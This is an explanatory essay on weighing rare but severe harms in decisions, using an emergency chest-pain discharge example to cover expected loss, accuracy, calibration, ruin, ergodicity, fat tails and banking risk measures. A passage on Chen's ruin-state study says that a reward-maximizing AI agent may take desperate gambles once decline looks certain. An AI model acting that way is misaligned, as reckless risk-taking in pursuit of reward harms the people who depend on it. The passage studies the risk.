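# Rare but severe harms in AI decisions: weighing them, and reasoning about how a decision could fail

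## Most likely outcome, average outcome and possible failure

Some decisions almost always turn out well but occasionally turn out very badly. A hospital may send home a patient who is almost certainly healthy, or a bank may lend to a borrower who will almost certainly repay. Over many such decisions, the harm from the few bad results can outweigh the benefit from all the good ones, so whoever makes them needs a way to account for unlikely harms. This matters for AI systems because they now advise people on questions such as whether to seek emergency care, and because a common way to build them is to train them to give the answer that is most often right.

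A decision of this kind raises three separate questions: what will probably happen, what the losses average out to, and how it could go badly wrong. A forecast of the most likely outcome, which statisticians call the mode, does not show how bad the other outcomes could be. The average is the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. (Economists speak of expected utility when the sum is over how good or bad each outcome is for someone, instead of over money or counts.) Seeing how the decision could go badly wrong requires a failure scenario, meaning a chain of events that leads from the decision to serious harm.

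Safety engineers treat weighing harms and reasoning about how a decision could fail as parts of one job. In 1981 Kaplan and Garrick described risk as a triplet of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They argue that people need estimates as well as scenarios to settle a trade-off, and that estimates made without scenarios give an incomplete picture. The picture is incomplete because people don't assign probabilities to events they haven't thought of.

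### The discharge decision

Suppose that an AI system does triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, in an emergency department. A patient has come in with chest pain. The system can discharge the patient or keep the patient for observation, with these losses:

| | Patient is well | Patient has a heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 0 | 1,000 |
| Keep for observation | 12 | 12 |

The numbers are made up and the units are arbitrary. The 12 stands for a bed, staff time and the patient's lost day, and the example assumes that observation always prevents the harm.

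Say the chance of a heart attack is 2%. The most likely result of discharge is then a loss of zero, and a system that goes by the most likely outcome sends the patient home. It would do the same if a missed heart attack had a loss of a million, because the size of the loss plays no part in finding the mode. The expected loss of discharge, on the other hand, is

0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 20

against a certain 12 for observation. Keeping the patient is better by 8. No single patient ever produces a loss of 20, of course; the figure makes sense over many. Discharge 1,000 patients like this one and about 20 of them go home with a heart attack, for a total loss of 20,000. Keep them all and the total is 12,000.

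People often confuse these two calculations and criticize one for a flaw in the other. A most-likely forecast ignores the rare harm, while an expected-loss calculation weights it by its probability, which is enough to reverse the decision here. If a system discharges this patient based only on the most likely outcome, that doesn't show that expected value overlooks rare disasters, because the system never computed an expected value. People do disagree about whether weighting harms by their probability is enough. Some decision rules give the worst cases more weight than that. Expected shortfall, for example, averages only the losses in a specified worst percentage of cases.

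Discharge and observation have the same expected loss when the probability of a heart attack times 1,000 equals 12, so the break-even probability is 1.2%. Keeping the patient has the lower expected loss whenever the probability is higher than that, and otherwise discharge does. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, which divides the loss from acting needlessly by the sum of that loss and the loss from failing to act. Keeping a well patient adds a loss of 12 compared with discharging one, and discharging a patient with a heart attack adds 988 compared with keeping one, so the formula also gives 12 / (12 + 988), or 1.2%.

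Doctors know the same calculation as the threshold model of Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* explains that the threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. With B = 988 and H = 12, the threshold is again 1.2%.

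That figure is close to medical practice. Most emergency physicians accept a miss rate below 1%, according to *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a survey of Dutch general practitioners. A doctor who applied 1% as a cut-off to each patient would treat a missed heart attack as about 99 times as bad as a needless observation. But a miss rate is an average over a group, so a department can stay under 1% while sending home a few patients whose own chance is well above that. Earlier studies cited in *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score* found that emergency departments mistakenly discharge between 2.1% and 4.6% of patients with a heart attack. Those are percentages of patients with heart attacks, whereas the 2% in the running example is a percentage of patients with chest pain.

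### What 98% accuracy can hide

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to a category. If 2% of patients have heart attacks, a classifier that labels every patient "well" is right 98 times in 100, and a hospital that follows it has an average loss of 20 per patient. A classifier that labels every patient "heart attack" is right only 2 times in 100, but its average loss is 12, so choosing the more accurate classifier would lead to a higher average loss.

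Accuracy can also give two classifiers the same score when their losses are very different. A classifier that catches all 20 heart attacks among 1,000 patients and raises 20 false alarms is 98% accurate, the same as the "everyone is well" classifier. But the hospital observes only 40 people, and the total loss is 480, compared with 20,000 for the "everyone is well" classifier.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, traced the problem to standard learning methods, which are designed to maximize accuracy. With two categories, this means using a probability threshold of 0.5, whatever the losses are. C4.5, a widely used method for building decision trees, often trims the whole tree down to a single node when all categories but one are rare, so every case gets the common label. Elkan proposed estimating probabilities first and then picking the action with the lowest expected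 loss, which can mean acting as if the less probable category were true. For example, a bank can rationally refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

Researchers still often evaluate classifiers by accuracy, despite its known limitation. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, explain that accuracy is equivalent to a weighted score that treats both kinds of error as equally bad. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at the machine-learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, with a share above 50% at each. Papers at the health conference CHIL leaned towards AUC-ROC, which measures how well a model ranks ill people above healthy ones and also leaves out how bad each error is.

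Tests on real chest-pain cases also show that a good average score doesn't make a model safe. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 9,302 hospital records to build a test in which a language model orders examinations one at a time and then commits to a diagnosis. They ran ten openly available models on 400 of the cases, 139 of which involved a condition that can kill quickly, such as a heart attack or a torn aorta. The models got between 24% and 45% of those 139 dangerously wrong. The model with the best overall score got 30% wrong, while two models with lower scores got 24% and 26% wrong. These differences amount to six or eight patients, so the exact order means little, and these were not the strongest models of 2026. When models failed, they would take one negative blood test as proof that the heart was not the cause. After ruling out the leading explanation,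 they never ordered the scan that would have found a torn aorta or a clot in the lung.

### A probability still needs losses

If accuracy is the wrong target, a model can be judged on its probabilities instead. The usual standard is calibration, which means that among the patients to whom the model gives 2%, 2 in 100 really do have a heart attack. Calibration is worth having, but it isn't enough. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a forecast which gives everybody the overall rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for guiding decisions. In the running example, it would put every patient at 2%, so all of them would stay, at a loss of 12 each.

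A better model might split the 1,000 patients into 800 with a 0.25% chance of a heart attack and 200 with a 9% chance. This model is also calibrated (2 heart attacks in the large group and 18 in the small one, 20 in all). The hospital discharges the 800, with an expected loss of 2,000, and keeps the 200, at a loss of 2,400, so the average loss per patient falls from 12 to 4.4. The most likely outcome for every patient is still "well", so a system that passes on only that outcome loses the whole improvement.

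Errors in the probability matter mainly near the threshold. A patient whose true risk is 20% stays even if the model estimates 60%, but a patient whose true risk is 2% is wrongly sent home if the model estimates 1%.

The threshold comes from the losses, which have to be specified separately from the probabilities. If a missed heart attack had a loss of 400 instead of 1,000, discharging a patient with a 2% chance of one would have an expected loss of 8, and sending the patient home would be right. When a system recommends an action without stated losses, its recommendation still implies some.

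ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, may be an example of this. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), researchers at its medical school tested the service on 60 scenarios, each in 16 variations, and it understated the urgency of more than half of the cases that doctors judged to be emergencies. In an asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting.

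In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reused these scenarios, asking several models for a probability and a recommendation in separate queries. On the clear-cut cases, the service had caught 48% of emergencies and needlessly sent about 10% of the others to hospital. The models' probabilities ranked the cases very well, including those from GPT-5-mini, which reportedly runs the service. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency is five or ten times as bad as a needless referral raised the share of emergencies caught by roughly half, with no rise in needless referrals. Much of the failure therefore looks like an unstated preference against over-referral. That preference does not explain all of it, because the service caught fewer emergencies than a threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught at the same false-alarm rate. Nobody outside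 OpenAI could reproduce the service's exact set-up.

Smaller models have trouble even when they are told the losses. In the training study that gives the break-even formula, Yamin and colleagues found that six small models, asked for a direct answer, contradicted their own stated probability in a quarter to a half of decisions. When the researchers left out one or both losses, so that no action could be justified, the models correctly identified what was missing or present in only 11% to 43% of cases. Extra training raised this to at least 93% for five of the six. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) documents a related fault, in which models keep answering as the penalty for a wrong answer rises well past the point where declining would be better. More capable models do better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single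 degree of belief from each model's replies to many versions of a question, and found that stronger models came closer to acting on a threshold in that belief.

### Risk and uncertainty

The example so far has treated the 2% chance of a heart attack as known. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known or measurable, from uncertainty, where they are not. Suppose the hospital begins to see patients of a kind that its records barely cover, and experts will say only that the chance of a heart attack is between 0.5% and 5%. The expected loss from discharge is then between 5 and 50, while the loss from observation is still 12, so the range doesn't show which option is better. Someone willing to assign degrees of belief across the range can use them to calculate an average probability and compare expected losses as before, because the expected loss here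 depends only on that average. Someone who thinks such an average would be made up needs a different kind of decision rule.

The probability of a rare harm is usually uncertain, because such harms leave few records. If the true chance of a heart attack is 2%, a run of 100 discharges without one still happens about 13% of the time. Even a rate of 1.2% looks implausible by the usual 5% standard of statistics only after about 250 such discharges in a row. Touzet and colleagues list further difficulties with AI: historical data is lacking, outside researchers have limited access, and developers train these systems instead of designing them part by part, so they have no blueprint for working out how a system will behave.

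### Three uses of "counterfactual"

A person can describe how a decision could lead to disaster before anyone can say how likely that is, so asking how it could go wrong is most useful when the probabilities are poorly known. Much of the writing on this calls such reasoning "counterfactual". The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the word in 1947 for "if" statements whose "if" part is false, and it now covers at least three largely unrelated activities.

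One takes place before the decision. The system is about to discharge the patient, and a doctor supposes that the patient has died at home and asks what happened. Perhaps the blood test came too early to show the damage. Premortems, planning exercises that start from an assumed failure, work this way. The supposition is a hypothetical because the decision hasn't been made yet, so there is no fact for it to contradict. Supposing the death doesn't make it any likelier than 2%, but it can suggest a useful check, such as a second blood test, and the result may well change that estimate.

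After an event, people can ask how it might have been worse. Psychologists call this a downward counterfactual. It starts from what really happened and changes one thing. Suppose the system recommended discharging a patient, but a nurse noticed that the patient was sweating and kept them on the ward. The patient had a heart attack there an hour later, and the staff treated it in time. If the nurse had been on a break, the patient would have been on a bus when the heart attack happened.

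The remaining use compares an outcome with what another action would have produced. If a patient goes home and dies of a heart attack, the patient is worse off by 988, because the example assumes that the patient would have lived under observation. Formal measures of counterfactual harm build on this comparison, and they need a default action to compare against. A right decision can leave a patient worse off than the alternative would have, and a wrong one can leave the patient better off. Discharging a patient with a 0.5% chance of a heart attack is right by expected loss, which is 5 for discharge and 12 for observation, but if that patient dies, the discharge has still left the patient far worse off than observation would have. Discharging a patient with a 2% chance is wrong by expected loss, even though the patient is better off for it 98 times in 100.

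## Why a rare but severe harm can deserve heavy weight

In the discharge example, weighting a heart attack by its 2% probability was enough to keep the patient in hospital. Many people who study disasters think that rare, severe harms often deserve more weight than a first calculation like that gives them. Some of their arguments correct the calculation's inputs, such as a probability that is too low or a loss that leaves something out. Others are objections to the rule of picking the lowest expected loss, even when every input is right. Defenders of expected value hold that most of the arguments only correct the inputs, so nobody needs a new rule. That defence works better against some of the arguments than others.

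### Small failure rates and large numbers

A system that fails in 0.1% of cases will fail about 1,000 times in a million decisions. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) notes that people in most AI fields might call a 99.9% success rate excellent, but argues that for a claim about safety, the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than the score. Commercial aviation has a much stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. At one per billion, a fleet flying 100 million hours a year would average one such failure every ten years, compared with 100,000 a year at a rate of 0.1% per hour. Navaie doesn't propose a similar target for AI, which lacks the accident records to check it against.

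The benefits of a decision grow with the number of times it is made, just as the harms do, so scale alone can't turn a good decision into a bad one. If a million patients each have a 0.5% chance of a heart attack, the expected loss is 5 million for discharge and 12 million for observation, so discharge is the right choice for the million, as it is for one patient.

The number of decisions a system makes affects how much it is worth spending to prevent failures. Suppose each failure has a loss of 1,000, and engineers could halve the 0.1% failure rate for a one-off cost of 100,000. A hospital that makes 10,000 decisions would avoid 5 failures and save 5,000, which is less than the work would cost. A developer whose system makes a million decisions would avoid 500 failures and save 500,000. Expected value already accounts for this difference if the calculation uses the right number of decisions.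 It is also most reliable when there are many decisions. If failures are independent, the number of failures in a million decisions at the original rate will nearly always be within about 65 of the expected 1,000.

### One fault in many copies

Copies of the same AI model may not fail independently. If 10,000 decisions each have a 1% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, about 100 will fail, give or take 10. If one model makes all 10,000 decisions, and the only risk is a 1% chance of a fault that would make them all fail, the average number of failures is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000.

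Insurers worry about common-cause failures like this because they rely on their customers not all having large losses in the same year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so one defect could produce claims from a large part of the market at once. An insurer with enough money for 200 claims would almost never run out if the 10,000 decisions failed independently, but with the shared fault it would have a 1% chance of going bankrupt. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude risks of this kind that they cannot yet cover, such as losses from the failure of a model provider that many customers depend on.

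A shared fault may not be worse overall. It leaves a 99% chance of no failures, testers can look for it in any copy, and a single repair fixes every copy. Someone who cares only about the expected number of failures should be indifferent between the two cases.

The difference shows up when 10,000 failures at once are more than 10,000 times as bad as one. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) describes this happening in Lombardy and New York in the spring of 2020, when COVID-19 overloaded hospitals and displaced other patients, many of them potentially in critical condition. Suppose that each of the first 500 failures has a loss of 1,000, and that each one after that has a loss of 2,000 because the hospitals are full. With independent failures the expected loss is about 100,000. With the shared fault it is

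0.01 × (500 × 1,000 + 9,500 × 2,000) = 195,000

Expected value therefore favours independent failures if the losses include the effects of overload. These effects can be very large. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could wipe out several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. If the losses simply add up, a person who still prefers independent failures is departing from expected value and needs a rule that gives extra weight to large total losses, such as expected shortfall.

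### Losses that end the game

Some losses rule out any recovery. A gambler who has lost everything can't place another bet, and an extinct species can't come back. With a 1% chance of ruin in each round, the probability of surviving 100 rounds is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, warn that people miss how such risks accumulate because they judge each one separately. If one risk of 1 in 10,000 seems reasonable, so does the next, and after 10,000 of them the chance of survival is again about 37%. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

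That conclusion assumes that people keep taking the risk and that it doesn't shrink. If the chance of ruin starts at 1% and halves each round, the probability of surviving forever is about 98%. Even a constant risk can take a very long time to matter. If the chance of ruin is one in a billion each year, the chance of ruin within a million years is only 0.1%.

Ordinary expected value can also account for ruin, as long as the calculation includes the future value lost to it. Suppose a risky option yields 1 in each round its user survives, with a 1% chance of ruin per round, and a safe option yields 0.7 every round. Over a single round, the risky option looks better, at 0.99 against 0.7. But over 100 rounds, people who always choose it get about 63 on average, because most of them are ruined before the end, while the safe option yields 70.

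*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) analyzes an agent that maximizes its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for slightly less. In one version, a safe move gains 1, while a risky move has a 65% chance of gaining 24 and otherwise loses 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The agent takes the safe move in the 30 positions nearest ruin, where a loss of 30 would ruin it, and the risky move further away. It is cautious only because ruin would take away all its later gains, and it has no built-in dislike of risk.

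The same calculation can also favor reckless choices. In another version, the safe move loses 16 each time and the risky move loses 18 on average, with a 40% chance of gaining 30. In the 16 positions nearest ruin, the safe move would end the game immediately, so the agent gambles. In all 69 declining situations that Chen tested, the agent gambled when it was close to ruin. A simple program that learned the value of each position by trial and error arrived at nearly the same values as the exact solution. An AI agent trained to maximize long-run reward may therefore avoid ruin while things are going well but take desperate risks once decline looks certain.

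Taleb and colleagues also make a stronger argument, which departs from expected value. Ruin lasts forever, they reason, so its harm is infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit could outweigh it. But if every option has some tiny chance of ruin, every option has an infinite expected loss, and a one-in-ten chance of ruin counts the same as a one-in-a-billion chance. Taleb and colleagues try to limit this problem by reserving the argument for irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harms that people can recover from. On these grounds, they called for severe limits on genetically modified crops but considered the possible harm from nuclear power comparatively limited.

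### Averages over time and averages over cases

The physicist Ole Peters has a different objection to expected value, which applies even when nobody is wiped out. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), Peters considers a coin toss in which heads raises a person's wealth by 50% and tails cuts it by 40%. The average result is a 5% gain per toss. But one head and one tail leave a person with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their starting wealth, a loss of about 5% per toss. If a huge number of people each start with $100 and toss the coin 100 times, they finish with about $13,150 on average, while the median person has about 52 cents. Only about 14% come out ahead, and a few enormous winners account for most of the average.

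A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one person equals its average over many possible cases. Wealth in this game isn't ergodic, and Peters argues that economists go wrong by averaging over cases the individual will never experience. Peters's alternative, often called ergodicity economics, is to maximize the rate at which wealth grows over time. The main justification, given in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), is that as the tosses continue, the probability that any one gambler's long-run rate is close to the 5% decline approaches one.

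The same problem can affect a learning agent. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), the agent chooses what share of its wealth to bet on each coin toss. Betting everything gives the highest expected return, but leaves the agent ahead on only one of the four possible paths through two tosses. If it bet a quarter of its wealth each time, a head and a tail would multiply that wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so its wealth would typically grow by about 0.6% per toss.

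Economists reply that Peters has mainly refuted maximizing expected money, which they gave up long ago. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed using the logarithm of wealth as its utility, so that each extra dollar matters less the richer a person is. The average change in this utility from the coin toss is about −0.05, so a person who maximizes it refuses the bet. Peters acknowledges that the two calculations match, but considers growth over time a better explanation than psychology. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) answers that expected utility is a way to choose between sets of possible results. It can apply to one person's single choice, and it doesn't require anyone to receive the average or the process to be ergodic.

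Doctor and colleagues also show how badly maximizing growth can fail. Starting from $10,000, one process always divides a person's wealth by 1,000 in each of three rounds, leaving a tiny fraction of a cent. Another multiplies it by 10 in each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by a number with 200,000 zeros. More than 99.9% of the time, the second process leaves the person with $10 million. But the rare loss is so extreme that it pulls the second process's average growth rate below the first's, so the growth rule recommends the first process, which guarantees poverty.

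In other cases, the growth rule is less cautious than expected utility. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares them for an investor dividing money between stocks and a safe asset. An expected-utility investor should put a fraction (μ − r) / (γσ²) into stocks, where μ − r is their expected return above that of the safe asset, σ is their volatility and γ is how strongly the investor dislikes risk. The growth rule fixes γ at 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. If stocks have an extra expected return of 4% and a volatility of 20%, a growth maximizer puts everything into them, while an investor with a γ of 4 puts in a quarter. Toda's harsher criticism is that ergodicity economics makes few testable predictions.

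Neuroscientists in Copenhagen tested one prediction of Peters's theory. Participants started with about $150 and made 312 choices between gambles with fixed dollar stakes, and 312 between gambles on fixed proportions of their wealth. They were more averse to risk in the proportional gambles, as predicted. Doctor and colleagues think participants may instead have been avoiding unclear odds, because proportional gambles are harder to judge and only 10 of each set of 312 choices counted towards the final payment. Matthew Ford and John Kay have separately objected that the theory evades uncertainty by applying only where no measurable uncertainty remains. Its supporters dispute this reading in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*.

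Peters's warning is most useful for decisions whose results compound for one owner, such as those of a trading agent that keeps reinvesting the same money. Even there, it doesn't necessarily require a new decision rule, because an expected-utility calculation over final wealth can include the compounding. The warning matters much less for the discharge decision, because one patient's heart attack doesn't multiply the loss for the next patient. Peters accepts that an average over cases can describe a group that pools its results, and a hospital's total losses are pooled in this way.

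### When a few events make up most of the loss

Taleb and colleagues explain heavy-tailed (or fat-tailed) quantities, where one extreme case can dominate the total, by contrasting wealth with weight. One person can be richer than the poorest two billion people combined, but nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives a more exact test, which compares the average of all cases above some high level with the level itself. For a thin-tailed quantity such as weight, the average is only slightly higher than the level. For a heavy-tailed loss, the average stays the same multiple of the level, however high the level is. If that multiple is three, losses above $10 million average $30 million, and losses above $100 million average $300 million. Disasters of this kind have no typical size, so people who plan for the worst one on record may face a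 much larger one next.

Records of rare, severe losses are often misleading. Suppose a business loses 1 in a normal year and has a 1% chance each year of losing 1,000 instead. Its average yearly loss is about 11. But 50 years of records have about a 61% chance of containing no bad year, and the business would then estimate its average loss at 1. If there is exactly one bad year in the 50, the estimate is about 21. The estimate is therefore usually too low, but too high after a disaster. Taleb and colleagues give the 2008 financial crisis as a case in which a long run of stable data, going back to the 1980s, misled people who relied on it.

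So far, the remedy is a better estimate of the average. The economist Martin Weitzman went further and argued that the average may have no finite value. The argument, which people call the dismal theorem, comes from Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets it out using C, future consumption after climate damage, as a proportion of today's. The value today of one extra unit of consumption in that future is

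M = β × C^(−η)

where β is a discount for the delay and η (eta) describes how quickly an extra unit becomes more valuable as people get poorer. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people living on a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people living on a hundredth.

A policy that protects future consumption is worth the average of M over all possible futures. If we ignore β, a 1 in 100 chance of consumption falling to a tenth adds 1 to that average, a 1 in 1,000 chance of it falling to a hundredth adds 10, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of it falling to a thousandth adds 100. If this pattern continues, each step is ten times less likely but adds ten times more, so the sum has no limit. Weitzman's probabilities fall even more slowly than these. He derives them from the fact that we don't know the true spread of possible climate outcomes and have to infer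 it from limited data. That uncertainty fattens the tail, and new data doesn't remove the problem.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumes that consumption cannot fall below a floor, which he calls D for "death". The theorem shows that the average grows without limit as the floor approaches zero. The result of a cost-benefit analysis may then depend mostly on the choice of floor. Weitzman relates the floor to the value of a statistical life, a measure of what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, so the choice isn't completely arbitrary.

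William Nordhaus, an economist who also works on climate change, disagreed about how often this situation arises. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepts that Weitzman makes an important point about choosing probability distributions, but finds that the theorem's conditions are limited and do not hold for a wide range of uncertain scenarios. Nordhaus (2010) describes them as conditions on both the structure of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. A small change to the example shows how much the structure of the uncertainty matters. If each further tenfold fall in consumption is 1,000 times less likely than the one before, the contributions are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the sum settles at about 1.11. Weitzman responded in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics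 (Weitzman, 2011).

Many practical losses also have a ceiling. An insurer can't pay out more than the combined limits of its policies, so its expected loss is finite, even if a few huge claims make up most of it. In such cases, heavy tails are a reason to use better inputs, especially estimates that don't treat the worst recorded event as the worst possible one. If there is no ceiling and the expected loss isn't finite, expected value can't rank the options, and choosing between them requires a floor like Weitzman's or a different rule.

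### When the estimate itself may be wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is really the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

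Suppose a report estimates the risk of disaster at about one in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 100. The possible flaw adds ten in a million, so the total risk is about eleven times the report's estimate, and most of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Even experts working on dangerous projects make such errors. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

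The possibility of flawed reasoning matters most when the estimated probability is extremely small. Before the Large Hadron Collider began operating, some people feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 1 in 10^40. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance of disaster is already about one in ten billion, and Mangano's far smaller figure makes no practical difference to it.

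Correcting for the chance that a model is wrong hardly matters for ordinary risks. If a model gives a patient a 2% chance of a heart attack, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is badly wrong changes that figure only slightly, even if the patient's true risk in that case would be 50%. A risk that rises elevenfold from one in a million is still only 11 in a million, far below the 1.2% threshold for keeping a patient in hospital. An increase that small is worth acting on only when the possible loss is enormous.

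The weak point of the method is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. In the first example, changing it from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million leaves the report's estimate practically unchanged. A bad argument for safety isn't evidence of danger, so the probability could be that low. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be for the collider, but think that anyone who assumes a very low value has to justify it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, similarly defends rough estimates on the grounds that when doing nothing is also a choice, people have to work with whatever probabilities they have.

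Ord and colleagues argue that the correction doesn't forbid everything, even though no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion has far more room to rise than to fall.

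Independent checks can remove most of the extra risk that comes from a flawed argument. If a second argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and its flaws are unrelated to those of the first, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The extra risk in the original example falls from ten in a million to one in a hundred million. The collider's later safety report used this approach, giving three arguments that each guarded against a possible failure of the others. Such checks seem uncommon in AI safety research. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim.

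This argument changes only the probability. Ord and colleagues present it as an application of ordinary decision theory, and it works equally well for people who want to give disasters extra weight.

### Harm to people who did not choose the risk

Betting your own savings is different from betting other people's. Taleb and colleagues treat personal risks as mostly a matter of individual preference, but hold that policymakers have a responsibility to protect society as a whole. Suppose a hospital could send home 1,000 patients with a mild infection, saving each of them a loss of 12, or 12,000 in total. The patients will recover either way, but each has a 1% chance of infecting someone outside, which would cause a loss of 1,000. The expected loss to outsiders is 10,000, so sending the patients home has an expected net benefit of 2,000, but the patients receive the benefit while outsiders bear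 the harm.

A hospital that counted only its own patients would calculate a benefit of 12,000 and no loss. The error is in the inputs, and including the outsiders corrects it. Some people also think that harm to those who never agreed to a risk should count for more. Here, any weight above 1.2 reverses the decision; a weight of 1.5 raises the loss to outsiders from 10,000 to 15,000. A defender of expected value can accept such a weight as part of how bad the outcome is, though someone has to choose the weight and defend it.

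Others hold that nobody may put strangers in serious danger for someone else's benefit, however large the total gain. This view departs from expected value. But nearly everything people do, including driving to work, puts strangers at some risk, so the view needs a way to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Consent can't be the only test, because a driver couldn't ask everyone on the road for permission.

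The safety case for a particle collider that opened at Brookhaven, in the United States, in 2000 included a study that put the chance of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year of operation. With 6.5 billion people alive, the figure Ord and colleagues use, a risk right at that limit would mean an expected 13 deaths a year, spread over people who mostly had never heard of the experiment. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that the calculation should also include the benefits, such as the small chance that new physics would one day save many lives. Once these are counted, it might be too strict to require a risk far below one in a million billion per year. But the paper also argues that benefits can only justify a risk, not make it negligible.

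## Decision rules for rare harms, and when a probability is too small to count

Anyone who wants to give rare harms extra weight has to decide how much, and a decision rule expresses that choice as a calculation. Bankers, economists and philosophers use very different rules. To compare them, suppose the patient with chest pain has a 1% chance of a heart attack instead of 2%. The losses are still 1,000 for a missed heart attack and 12 for observation.

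### Six rules for one patient

The expected loss of discharge is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. That is less than 12, so a hospital that minimizes expected loss now sends the patient home.

Value at risk (VaR), a measure from banking, is the loss that an option exceeds only with a stated small probability. At the 5% level,

VaR = the smallest x for which P(loss > x) ≤ 0.05

Discharge leads to a loss above zero only 1% of the time, so its 5% VaR is 0, compared with 12 for observation. A hospital that minimized VaR would discharge this patient even if the loss from a missed heart attack were a billion. Choosing by the most likely outcome has the same flaw, because neither measure depends on how bad the harm is until the chance of a heart attack passes a cut-off. The cut-off is 5% for the 5% VaR and 50% for the most likely outcome.

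VaR can also change sharply with the number of patients grouped together. Among five independent patients like this one, the chance of at least one heart attack is 4.9%, so the VaR of discharging all five is 0. Among six, the chance is 5.9% and the VaR rises to 1,000. A department that reported its VaR in batches of five would appear to have no risk.

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases:

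ES = (sum of probability × loss over the worst 5% of cases) / 0.05

The worst 5% of discharges consist of the 1% in which the patient has a heart attack and another 4% in which nothing happens. The expected shortfall is therefore (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.05 = 200, and the hospital keeps the patient. Banking regulators have moved from VaR to expected shortfall for market risk, largely because VaR doesn't measure the size of the worst losses. But the result depends heavily on the chosen share. The expected shortfall is 1,000 over the worst 1% of cases, 20 over the worst half, and 10 over all cases, which is the expected loss.

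The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a more flexible rule, risk-weighted expected utility. As Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, sets it out, the calculation starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(at least xᵢ)) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁))

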